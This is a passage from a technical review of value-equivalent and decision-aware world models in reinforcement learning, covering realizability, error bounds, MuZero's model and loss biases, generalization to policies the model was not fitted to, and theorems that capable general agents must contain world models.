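| More on key pickups and door openings | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Less on relevant dimensions | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More on relevant dimensions | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant dimensions only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

The model trained only on the relevant dimensions had the lowest relevant error but almost never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues explain that its simulated futures drifted away from the situations it had seen in training. The error scores came from ordinary sequences of actions, so they did not measure errors in the futures that the planner explored. Averaging also hid errors about rare events. Another network, trained on purely random behavior, had seen very few key pickups and never learned that picking up the key lets the agent open the door. It never reached the goal, although its total error matched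 that of noise models that succeeded 97% of the time.

These failures are consistent with the theory of value equivalence, because a network that misjudges the key also misjudges the values of policies that use it. But they show that removing irrelevant details from the training target is not a reliable way to obtain a value-equivalent model. The researchers also knew which dimensions mattered, because they had built the grid and solved its 16,384 relevant states exactly. An embedded agent would lack this knowledge, and the researchers' attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model failed.

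## Must the agent's set of models still contain a correct one?

The exact theorems about value equivalence assume that the agent's set of models contains a value-equivalent one, which need not be a true model of its world. This is still a realizability assumption, although a weaker one than in Bayesian learning. The warehouse robot can meet it with its four-number model of the aisle. But the exact theorems give no guarantee for an agent if every model small enough for it to use is wrong about values.

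### The true model or none

The assumption is harder to meet when the model must be value-equivalent for more policies and functions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that only the true model is equivalent for all of them, so a class that leaves out the true model contains no such model. The argument about Emmy suggests that an embedded agent's class will leave it out. If so, the agent can use the theory only with a weaker requirement, such as equivalence for fewer policies or functions.

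Proper value equivalence (PVE) is a weaker requirement because a model only has to give correct value functions. Grimm and colleagues point out that a larger class of acceptable models is more likely to include one the agent can represent. They trained 120 randomly initialized models in the four-rooms environment for each of six targets, which compared the model with the environment after 1, 30, 40, 50 or 60 Bellman updates, or in the limit of infinitely many. Targets with more Bellman updates produced a wider variety of trained models, including a wider variety that led to good policies.

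A likely overlap is not a guaranteed one. The 2020 paper concedes that designers should not generally expect any available model to reach zero loss, and the 2021 paper leaves a theory "whose assumptions hold in practice" to future work. (Infra-Bayesianism also weakens realizability, by asking only for a coarsening, a less detailed hypothesis that is true of the environment.)

Sometimes an approximate model is good enough. The supplement to *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three states, in which the agent earns 1 whenever it enters or stays in the first state. From the other two states it always returns to the first. In the first state it can choose action a or action b, which have different probabilities of keeping it there. In every model available to the agent, staying in the first state and moving from it to the third are equally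 likely, so the modeled probability of staying can never exceed 0.5.

| Probability of staying in the first state | Action a | Action b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | a |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3 | 0.4 | b |
| Model with the lowest value-equivalence loss | 0.5 | 0.4 | a |

No available model is value equivalent, but the closest one still leads the agent to the right action, while the maximum-likelihood model does not. This depends on the numbers, though. If the probability of staying were 0.9 under action a and 0.5 under action b, the closest model would assign 0.5 to both, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing a is worth about 9.1 from the first state and always choosing b about 6.6, so a wrong guess would substantially lower the agent's return.

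### What survives when every model is wrong

A simple argument limits the damage. Take a set of policies, and suppose that a model misjudges the value of each by at most $e$. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that the model ranks best and $\pi^*$ the one that is really best in the set. Writing $\tilde v$ for the model's values and $v$ for the true ones,

$$v_{\tilde\pi} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{\tilde\pi} - e \;\ge\; \tilde v_{\pi^*} - e \;\ge\; v_{\pi^*} - 2e$$

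The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\tilde\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ under the model. The agent therefore loses at most $2e$ compared with the best policy in the set. This holds even if no available model is true or value equivalent.

Suppose values run from 0 to 100, $e$ is 3, and the best policy is worth 80. The model's estimate for that policy is then at least 77. A policy worth 74 could also have an estimate of 77, and if the two tied and the agent chose the worse one, it would get 6 less than it could have. A policy worth 73 has an estimate of at most 76, so the agent never chooses it.

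The limit has to hold for every policy in the set. A planner looks for the highest estimate, so it tends to find the policies that the model overrates most. Suppose the set has 1,000 policies and the model is exactly right about 999 of them, the best of which is worth 80, but rates the last one at 90 when it is worth 10. The average error is only 0.08, yet the agent chooses the overrated policy and gets 70 less than it could have.

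The agent also cannot calculate $e$ from its model alone, because $e$ is the gap between the model's values and the environment's, and the model gives only the former. The agent can estimate a policy's true value by following it for a while, but a set of policies large enough to include a good one will usually include many that the agent never tries. So the argument replaces an assumption about what the agent's class of models contains with an assumption about how wrong the chosen model is, and the agent may be unable to check either.

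### Bounds for approximately equivalent models

Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, prove a bound with the same factor of two and then work out how large the error in values can be. Their bound starts from quantities closer to what training measures. Training typically compares the results of $k$ Bellman updates, and it applies them to estimated value functions, since the agent doesn't know the true ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the updates, over all policies and states, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the estimated value functions. A policy that is optimal in the model then loses, in any state, at most

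$$\frac{2\,(\varepsilon + 2\gamma^k \delta)}{1-\gamma^k}$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so values lie between 0 and 100. If the model's one-step updates are accurate to 0.01 and the value functions are exact, the agent loses at most 2. If the value functions are off by 1, the bound rises to 398, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100. Comparing 100 updates instead of one makes the bound much less sensitive to errors in the value functions. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.6 and $\delta$ still at 1, the bound is about 4. But checking 100 updates requires much longer stretches of experience under each policy.

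Before this work, the only interesting models with a performance guarantee were those that are exactly PVE for all deterministic policies. Now every model with bounded rewards has some guarantee, because it meets the conditions if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, but the guarantee may be too weak to rule anything out.

Grimm and colleagues also note that an agent does not directly control $\varepsilon$. Training on more functions covers the true value functions better, but a small model then fits each function less well. They tested this trade-off in the four-rooms environment by varying the rank of the models and the number of randomly generated functions, with 10 runs for each combination. Among the lowest-rank models, some trained on only a few functions led to better policies than those trained on more.

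### When the relevant quantity is too hard to compute

These bounds help only if some available model has a small error. Ignoring irrelevant detail does not always produce such a model, because the agent may be unable to model even the relevant quantity.

Suppose a machine shows the agent a random 100-bit number, and the agent must guess the last bit of a certain program's output after the program runs on that number for a trillion steps. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then the machine shows another number. The agent knows the program but has only one second to answer, and we assume no shortcut exists. This world has no irrelevant details for a model to leave out. The agent has only two actions and needs to predict only the reward.

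Even a model that is value equivalent for one policy, "always guess 0", must give the correct reward for every number, so it must contain every answer. A table of the answers would have $2^{100}$ entries, about $10^{30}$, and running the program takes too long, so the agent's class contains no value-equivalent model. A model that cannot distinguish the answers can do no better than predict a reward of 0.5 for every guess, which is wrong by 0.5 every time.

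*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a similar case in game theory, where a player has to decide whether a random odd number is prime. Traditional game theory recommends computing the correct answer, however many digits the number has.

The capacity bound that Arumugam and Van Roy prove doesn't solve the problem either, because it measures information and not computation. If the agent knows the program, an ideal reasoner in its place would have nothing left to learn about the answers. The agent therefore needs zero bits and the bound on its regret is zero, but only because the bound ignores the computation the algorithm needs to find the optimal policy. We could instead treat the answers as unknown coin flips. An agent that can store only a tiny fraction of them then has a distortion of about 0.25, and the second term of the bound, $2KH\sqrt{0.25}$, equals $KH$, which is all the reward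 available. Arumugam and Van Roy also analyze a less demanding distortion that compares only the values of actions under optimal play, but here that also depends on the answers.

### Is the best available policy a fair benchmark?

A defender of decision-aware models can reply that nobody with one second to answer could do better, so the agent should be compared with the best policy it can represent. This reply gets some support from the 2020 paper's point that a limited agent needs only a model equivalent for its own policies and value functions. But the agent may be unable to represent even that model. In the guessing game, it can easily follow the policy "always guess 0" but cannot hold a model that is value equivalent for that policy.

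The reply works better if we compare average values over all the numbers the machine might show. Every policy the agent can run earns about 0.5 on average, so a model that always predicts 0.5 has an error $e$ close to zero for all of them. The agent therefore does almost as well as the best policy it can run.

The averaging is essential because a benchmark that picked the best available policy separately for each number would require a perfect score. For any single number in the guessing game, either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" is right. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) makes a similar point, treating an agent's choice as a choice of program. If the agent chooses after seeing the number, either the program that just prints "prime" or the one that just prints "not prime" is optimal, but the agent doesn't know which.

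Even with averaging, the benchmark can reveal mistakes. The same paper lets the agent answer "pass" when a quick test fails to settle the question. Suppose passing scores 0.6 in the guessing game. Then the best policy the agent can run is to pass every time, and the agent will find it if its model estimates each policy's average value with an error below 0.05. An agent that overrates its guesses scores 0.1 less per round. To avoid this, the model has to treat a settled mathematical fact as uncertain. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) allows for this by letting an agent with limited resources believe that a prime number is not prime, although no possible world makes that true.

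The benchmark is reasonable for judging how well an agent uses its resources, but an agent that can represent only bad policies can still meet it. A designer who wants good results has to show separately that the agent can represent a good policy, and value equivalence does not help with that.

### Models of a state the agent never sees

The theory also assumes that the agent knows what state it is in. The 2020 paper states this assumption and adds that, in general, an agent receives only observations and has to construct its state from them. Grimm and colleagues likewise describe PVE as a theory of learning models once a representation of the state is given. An embedded agent never observes the true state of the world, which includes what is behind every wall and the agent's own hardware.

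Suppose the robot's camera shows the same picture in two aisles, and the robot is equally likely to be in either. Driving on is worth 10 in the first aisle and 0 in the second, while turning back is worth 4 in both. A model that treats the picture as the state can give driving on only one value, the average of 5, so the robot always drives on and gets 5 on average. A robot that remembered its last turn could drive on in the first aisle and turn back in the second, for an average of 7. The error $e$ doesn't measure this loss, because the model gives the exact average value of every policy that relies on the picture alone.

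One formal remedy is to treat the whole history as the state, so that it includes everything the agent has observed. But the number of states then grows exponentially with the history's length. With ten possible pictures and two actions, there are $20^{20}$ histories of 20 steps, or about $10^{26}$. In practice the agent has to compress its history, and the theorems then apply only if the compressed version keeps everything that the relevant values depend on, which is another realizability assumption.

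MuZero learns its summary and its model together, and its results show that this can work. In Go, however, the board shows almost everything that matters, and the proof connecting MuZero's loss to PVE starts from the true state. The 2020 paper leaves open whether training for value equivalence would also produce a suitable summary.

### How training can miss a correct model

Even if the agent's set of models contains a value-equivalent one, training may not find it. Maximum likelihood can miss it, and so can some losses designed to find it.

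Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) prove in *λ-models* that MuZero's value learning is biased in environments that involve chance, even when the agent starts with a perfect model of the probabilities. The loss compares the value of a next state sampled from the model with a target based on the real next state. The two states come from the same distribution, but they often differ. Suppose a coin flip leads to either a good state worth 10 or a bad one worth 0. Whichever state the model samples, the real state is good half the time and bad half the time, so training pulls both states' values towards 5. The average is still correct, but the agent can no longer tell which state it should try to reach.

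Voelcker and colleagues looked for the effect in a simulated humanoid that learns to run while random noise disturbs its actions. With a little noise, no method's performance dropped. At the highest noise level, MuZero's loss did no better than a baseline that ignored values, while the loss from Farahmand's iterative method kept some advantage.

In 2025 the same researchers, with one new co-author, traced the problem to randomness in the model rather than in the environment. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* calls a loss uncalibrated if minimizing it can lead to a wrong answer even when a correct one is available. By this definition, MuZero's loss is calibrated for models that predict a single next state, as the original MuZero's does, but uncalibrated for models that assign probabilities to possible next states.

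The flaw also affects the training of the model itself. If the agent samples one next state from a probabilistic model and compares its value with that of the real next state, the expected loss is, apart from noise that no model can remove,

$$(\text{error in expected value})^2 + \text{variance of the predicted values}$$

The second term penalizes a model for being uncertain, even when the uncertainty is correct. Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the environment also has a state worth 4 that never comes next. The true model has no error in expected value, but its variance is 25, so its loss is 25. A model that always predicts the state worth 4 has no variance and an expected value that is wrong by 1, so its loss is 1 and training favors it over the true model.

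The remedy is to sample the model at least twice, estimate the variance, and subtract it from the loss. The true model's loss then falls to 0, while the other model's stays at 1. An agent can do this because it can sample its own model repeatedly, whereas it usually can't replay a real moment. The correction makes the loss calibrated for learning the model, but it doesn't fully fix MuZero's way of learning values, because it ensures only that the values are right on average, not in each state. The 2025 paper therefore recommends learning the values with a separate, standard method.

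In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate value estimates except when the environment was nearly deterministic. On harder tasks, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for a simulated humanoid but made less difference for a simulated dog.

A designer can also avoid the problem by using a model that predicts a single next state. The 2025 paper proves that such a model can give the correct expected value even in a random environment, provided that values change continuously across a connected space of states. If the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, some state must be worth the average, 5, and the model can predict that one. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model, and it covers only one value function at a time. A state worth 5 under one policy may be worth 2 under another, so a prediction that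 is right for the first policy can be wrong for the second.

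## What happens when the agent considers policies the model was not fitted to?

A value-equivalent model can give exact values for every policy in its training set and still be badly wrong about a policy outside it. If that policy is the best one, the agent may never find it. Models trained for prediction share most, but not all, of this problem.

### Leaving out one policy

Grimm and colleagues warn that, without extra knowledge of the environment or the agent, a designer cannot safely leave any deterministic policy out of the set that proper value equivalence (PVE) covers. PVE does not require the model's value for an omitted policy to match the true value. If that policy is the only optimal one and its value under the model is too low, planning can produce a worse policy.

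Suppose a warehouse robot has two actions, left and right. In the loading bay, going left delivers a small parcel, which earns 5 and ends the shift. Going right earns nothing and takes the robot to a back room. There, going left ends the shift with nothing, while going right delivers a large parcel, which earns 10 and ends the shift. With a discount factor of 0.9, the only optimal policy is to go right twice, which is worth 9 from the bay.

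Now suppose a model wrongly predicts that going right in the bay ends the shift with no reward, but is otherwise correct.

| Action in the bay | Action in the back room | True value from the bay | Model's value from the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 5 | 5 |
| Left | Right | 5 | 5 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 9 | 0 |

The model also gives every policy its true value in the back room, so it is PVE for the first three policies. Its error about the bay does not change the value of the third policy, which earns nothing whether or not the robot reaches the back room. But a robot that plans with this model delivers the small parcel and gets 5 instead of 9. When the omitted policy is included, $e$ is 9, so the bound of $2e$ on the agent's loss is 18, which is too loose to be useful.

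Together, the first three policies use every action in both rooms, so the robot does not lack data about any action. If it tried these policies from both rooms and trained a model to predict what happens next, the model would learn that going right leads to the back room and that going right again earns 10, and planning would then find the best policy. The value-equivalent model fails in this example because it leaves out a fact that matters only for the policy it was not fitted to.

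### A circular requirement

The agent needs a model to find good policies, but to fit the model it must already know which policies are worth considering. Fitting the model to every policy does not solve this problem, because the PVE loss uses the true value function of each policy, and an agent that already had all those value functions could pick the best policy without a model.

Grimm and colleagues remove part of the difficulty. Many algorithms estimate a policy's value function by repeatedly improving a guess. The agent can train its model on these guesses as they approach the true values, so it can learn the policy's values and fit the model to them at the same time. However, the agent must already have chosen that policy to evaluate.

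In practice, designers fit a model to a few policies and hope it will also be accurate for others. The definition of PVE gives no reason to expect this, as the robot's model shows. Researchers have to test how well each model generalizes to other policies.

### How well MuZero's model generalizes

In the most direct test, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023, last revised in October 2024), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The environments involved no chance, and MuZero's model predicts a single next state, so the models' errors cannot be explained by the flaw that *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* finds in MuZero's loss when it is used to train probabilistic models.

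The researchers compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost exact over short sequences, but the error grew with length, even though no sequence was longer than the 5 or 10 steps the model predicted in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

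The model was less accurate for policies it was not fitted to. The researchers took every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's errors were larger for less likely sequences. The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate policies that the same agent learned later. The errors were large in the pole and landing tasks, which limits how far an early model can guide the agent towards a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because that test covered only five steps.

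These errors also affected planning. MuZero's search normally uses a policy prior, which favors actions to which its learned policy gives high probability. He and colleagues replaced it with a prior that weighted all actions equally. To test the model itself, they also replaced the search's learned value estimates with random play inside the model. Without the policy prior, the search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much worse than a search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. With the prior, searching improved on the learned policy in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout.

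He and colleagues conclude that the prior steers the search towards actions about which the model is accurate. This makes MuZero more reliable but keeps the agent close to what it already does. The study covers one algorithm and three fairly simple tasks. It did not test models trained to predict observations, which He and colleagues suggest might generalize better when data are scarce. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had already added a loss for predicting observations to MuZero in five environments. The model became more faithful to the environment, but the agent's performance hardly changed.

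Later work helps explain how MuZero plays so well with such a model. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024, revised July 2025), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained a network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures of the game. They studied Go on a small board, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and three Atari games. The pictures became less accurate as the model looked further ahead, especially in Atari. They were also less accurate for situations from early in training, which were unfamiliar to the finished agent. In Gomoku, the search explored impossible positions in which play continued after one side had won, but the model's values still matched the game's result up to about ten moves past its end.

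MuZero's search averages many value estimates, and Guei and colleagues found that in Go this made the error much smaller, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stopped growing. These tests compared the model's forecasts with MuZero's own evaluations of the positions that followed, so they could not detect errors that the two shared. Averaging over more simulations also does not always help, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of them. Averaging can only cancel errors if some estimates are too high and others too low. In the robot's model, every simulation that goes right in the bay ends with nothing, so more simulations would never reveal the large parcel.

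### Errors that the agent's own experience cannot reveal

An agent may be unable to detect such an error however long it runs. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an agent that has three actions. The first action never earns a reward, the second earns a reward of 10 with some unknown probability, and the third always earns 10. The agent's model predicts that all three earn nothing. The agent's planner compares only the first two actions and picks the first if they tie. The agent therefore always takes the first action and earns nothing, as the model predicts.

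The agent loses 10 in every episode, but it cannot tell from its records whether the model or the planner caused the loss. If the second action always works, the model caused all of it, because a correct model would have led the planner to choose that action. If the second action never works, the planner caused it, because it never considers the third action, whatever the model predicts. Since the records are identical in both cases, any method that uses them to divide the loss between the model and the planner will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 5 on average.

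The theorem assumes the agent follows only its usual policy. If the agent tried the second action repeatedly, that would settle the question. Zhu and colleagues also built 400 simulated pairs of worlds that differed only in the result of one untried action. Targeted trials raised the accuracy of the diagnosis from 50.25%, about as good as guessing, to 100%.

Training the model for prediction would not help, because the model in this example already predicts everything the agent observes. An agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes, as Leike points out, and this is true for any kind of model.

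### Models that rank policies wrongly

Even a very accurate model will usually rank some policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. The paper proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can slightly adjust its action probabilities.

The proof treats a policy's value as a function of its action probabilities, with one function for the model and another for the environment. If the two functions increase fastest in different directions at any policy, some small change to that policy raises its value in one and lowers it in the other. If the directions agree everywhere, the two functions rank all policies identically. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

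The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and it excludes models in which all policies are equally good. It covers models trained for prediction as well as decision-aware ones. It does not apply to a model that ranks all policies correctly, such as one that is PVE for every policy, however wrong the model's other predictions are. A model that is PVE only for deterministic policies may misrank some randomized policies, but it still leads to an optimal policy, so an exploitable model does not always cause a bad decision.

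The paper also gives a limit on how serious the wrong rankings can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability in any transition. With a discount factor of 0.9, values go up to 10. If policy A has the higher value in the model but policy B has the higher value in the environment, the gap between their values cannot exceed about 0.83 in both. With a discount factor of 0.99, values go up to 100 and this limit rises to about 50.

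These limits depend on prediction error, so they can make a decision-aware model look worse than it is. The model that always sends the robot to the left charger misplaces half the probability, yet it ranks every policy correctly. A limit based on values is more informative here. Suppose the model's values for two policies are each within $e$ of the true values. If one policy's value is higher by more than $e$ in the model, the other policy's true value cannot be higher by more than $e$.

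### A wall that the tests missed

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies world models that a language model writes as computer programs, and shows how much an agent can lose through a single omission. In one task, a cart can collect a small reward by moving left, while a larger reward lies out of reach behind a wall on the right. To be accepted, a program must predict every step of 40 runs in which the cart moves at random, to within $10^{-9}$.

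About 1.1% of random runs hit the wall, so the chance that all 40 runs miss it is $(1 - 0.0114)^{40}$, or about 63%. If they all miss it, a program that omits the wall passes the test perfectly. But a planner that uses this program drives the cart right, hits the wall, and keeps pushing until the episode ends. With a handwritten program of this kind, the planner earned about 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 for the same planner using the true dynamics.

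Aguilar Martín then asked two versions of GPT-5.4 to write the program from a description that left out the wall. In 20 of 40 independent samples, no run touched the wall. All 20 resulting programs passed the test, and all led the planner to push against the wall. A stricter test would not have caught them, because they were exact everywhere except at the wall.

This failure occurs in models trained for prediction because the test measured only predictive accuracy. Aguilar Martín proves that if no run reaches the wall, no learner can discover it by checking predictions against those runs. The learner would need prior knowledge or a better description. Training on values would not have helped either, because the wall did not affect the rewards in those 40 runs.

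### Is it enough to keep refitting the model?

A defender of decision-aware models can reply that the model doesn't have to cover every policy in advance. The agent can refit the model as the policy improves, as MuZero does, so that the model stays accurate about the policies the agent is currently considering.

This works well when the model overrates a policy, because the planner tries that policy and the disappointing results become training data. In the cart task, the first attempt to drive right would reveal the wall. But the learner must still draw the correct conclusion from those data. GPT-5.4 wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the data included contact with a simple barrier, but when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, none of 156 attempts in the study recovered the rule.

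Refitting alone does not help when the model underrates a policy, because the agent has no reason to try that policy. The warehouse robot expects 5 from the small parcel and gets 5, so refitting leaves its model unchanged. The robot has to explore, and it has to combine the unfamiliar first move with the correct second one. If it goes right in the bay and then left in the back room, it earns nothing, as the model predicts.

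This requirement becomes much harder to meet with more rooms. Suppose the robot has to choose correctly in 20 rooms in a row, each wrong choice ends the shift, and only the last room contains a reward. A robot choosing at random would succeed about once in a million shifts. A robot that learned to predict where each door leads could return to the last room it had reached and try an untested door, so it would need at most 21 shifts. Training only on values gives the model no signal for distinguishing these rooms until the robot finds the reward.

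*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) gives a guarantee for refitting that holds even if the agent's set of models does not contain the true one. In each round, the agent collects half its new data from its current policy and half from a separate source of exploration. It then refits the model to all its data and plans again. The current policy's data show where the model is too optimistic, and the exploration data cover actions that the policy would not take.

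The guarantee requires the planner to work well and some available model to fit the collected data closely. It also depends on how well the exploration covers the behavior of a good policy. For each state and action, Ross and Bagnell divide how often the good policy uses it by how often the exploration does. The largest of these ratios multiplies the effect of the model's errors. If a good policy spends 20% of its time on a state and action that make up 1% of the exploration, the largest ratio is at least 20. If the exploration never includes them, the guarantee does not apply to that policy.

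Ross and Bagnell measure the model's error by its predictions, so their guarantee may not hold for a model trained on values. The robot's model has no value error for the first three policies, even on data that include every action. To refit such a model, the agent must explore both the right actions and good behavior after them.

Ross and Bagnell suggest taking the exploration data from human demonstrations, expert knowledge, or a route that the designers want the system to follow. In each case, someone already knows roughly what good behavior looks like. An agent without this help has to test unfamiliar actions itself. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of trials needed to confirm an improvement grows with the inverse square of its size, so an improvement one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many trials to confirm.

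The method also restarts the system after each trial. This is easy with a simulated helicopter, one of the tasks Ross and Bagnell used, but an embedded agent usually cannot restart its world. A bad experiment may therefore leave it unable to try anything else.

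## What happens when the reward or the goal changes?

If a version of the board game Othello let the agent win on its first move by pressing a button, an agent trained on it would learn to press the button and wouldn't need to learn anything else. Its model could be wrong about every ordinary move and still give the correct value for the agent's policy. If the designer then removed the button, or stopped rewarding the agent for pressing it, the agent would have no model of Othello to fall back on.

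A trained network may contain more information than its task requires. A large network that learned about many games before this one may retain that information, but a small network trained only to copy the winning move would not acquire it.

A model that is PVE for every deterministic policy would cope better, because it has to give the right value to policies that ignore the button and play on. But even this model is tied to one reward. The model that always sends the robot to the left charger has correct values only because the two chargers have the same reward. If the designer starts paying the robot 10 for ending its shift at the right charger and nothing at the left one, a shift is worth 5 on average, but the model predicts 0. (An infra-Bayesian law describes the environment without reference to a reward, so a new reward does not make it false.)

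### Enough rewards determine the whole model

Every additional reward that a model must handle leaves it less freedom, and linear algebra shows when none is left. Fix one policy, and suppose the reward depends only on the current state. Let $r$ list the reward in each state, $v$ list the values, and $P$ be the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities, with one row for each current state. The value function satisfies $v = r + \gamma P v$, so

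$$v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ turns any reward into the corresponding values, and it does not depend on the reward.

Suppose an environment has $n$ states, and a model with transition matrix $\tilde P$ gives correct values for $n$ linearly independent rewards, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Then $(I - \gamma \tilde P)^{-1}$ and $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ give the same results for $n$ independent inputs, so they are the same matrix. Their inverses are also equal, so $\tilde P = P$. Repeating this for the policies "always take action a", "always take action b" and so on recovers the transition probabilities for every action, and so the whole environment.

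A case with two states shows the calculation. A robot is in either the loading bay or the back room, and its policy is always to drive. From the bay it has an even chance of staying there, and from the back room it always returns to the bay. With a reward of 1 in the bay, 0 in the back room and a discount factor of 0.5, the bay is worth 1.6 and the back room 0.8. If a model says that the robot stays in the bay with probability $p$ and returns from the back room with probability $q$, correct values require

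$$1.6 = 1 + 0.5\,[\,1.6p + 0.8(1-p)\,], \qquad 0.8 = 0.5\,[\,1.6q + 0.8(1-q)\,]$$

The only solution is $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, so the model must be the true one. One reward is enough here because each row of probabilities adds up to 1, so it has only one unknown. If there were two back rooms, each worth 0.8, the same equations would determine the probability of leaving the bay but not how that probability is split between the two rooms. A second reward that gave the rooms different values would determine the split.

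In general, $n - 1$ rewards are enough, as long as they and a constant reward are linearly independent. A constant reward is no use as a test, because it produces the same values whatever the transition probabilities are. For the robot with ten lamps, which has 2,048 states and two actions, this means 2,047 rewards under each of two policies. The resulting value functions contain 8,384,512 numbers, as many as the full model has free parameters, so ignoring the lamps no longer saves anything.

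In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove more general results for agents that follow a different policy for each goal. The results assume exact values for every action in every state. With as many goals as states, almost any choice of rewards determines the transition probabilities. In a deterministic environment, almost any single reward is enough, because it gives every state a different value, and an action's value then reveals which state comes next. A maze with one exit is an exception, since squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues also construct environments with random transitions that no single reward can identify, even with values for every policy and every discount factor.

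The number of goals can be much smaller than the number of states if each action has few possible outcomes. When an action can lead to at most $N$ known states, $N - 1$ goals are usually enough. For example, if each action takes a robot to one of five known squares, it usually needs only four goals, however large the warehouse. But each outcome is a state of the whole environment, so if the warehouse has ten lamps that flicker at random, a single action can have more than a thousand outcomes.

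Letcher and colleagues also found that trained agents can contain more information about their environment than their goals seem to require. They trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then searched for the model that best explained the agents' learned values. The model they found was almost exact, even though the values were rough. Policies trained entirely inside it were nearly optimal at reaching a particular speed of rotation, although none of the original agents' goals had involved speed. In another task, an agent trained on position goals and one trained on velocity goals contained almost the same model.

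This is encouraging for agents whose goals change, but less so for agents with limited capacity. Across arm-control networks of different sizes, the agents that performed best also contained the most accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. The tasks were also small and fully observed, and the researchers, not the agents, extracted the models and planned with them.

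### Agents that are good at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar conclusion from an agent's behavior alone, without assuming that the agent computes values or has a model. They assume that it can achieve many goals. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

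The theorem requires the agent to be competent at every goal up to some depth $n$ greater than 1. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and must not randomize. Under these conditions, anyone who can ask the agent what it would do for each goal can estimate every transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

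$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.011 at depth 5,001.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot must try a sticky door 100 times. With its first action, it must commit to one of two goals: getting through at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. A competent robot commits to whichever is more likely. It chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 5 and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 90. If it switches when $r$ is about 30, the door must open about 30% of the time. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

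These bets can make any transition matter, including a lamp's, so the agent cannot treat anything as irrelevant. The agent with the "win" button is not a counterexample, because it has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for agents whose goals concern only the very next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

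The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes competence at every goal, which is a very strong condition, but weaker conditions give similar results. In a random environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires competence only on average over the bets and allows the agent to randomize. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that for agents that do not randomize, choices between two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks faster as depth increases.

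### What this means for an agent too small for the full model

The theorem also limits what a small agent can do. If an agent has no room for an accurate model of its environment in any form, its policy cannot contain one, so it must fall short on some goals that a larger agent could achieve. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

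The theorem does not strictly apply to embedded agents, which never see the full state of the world and can take actions they cannot undo. Also, an accurate model of a world with many states is not always too big, since a regular world can have a short description. Richens and colleagues expect the limits to be even stronger in more realistic environments, but they do not prove this.

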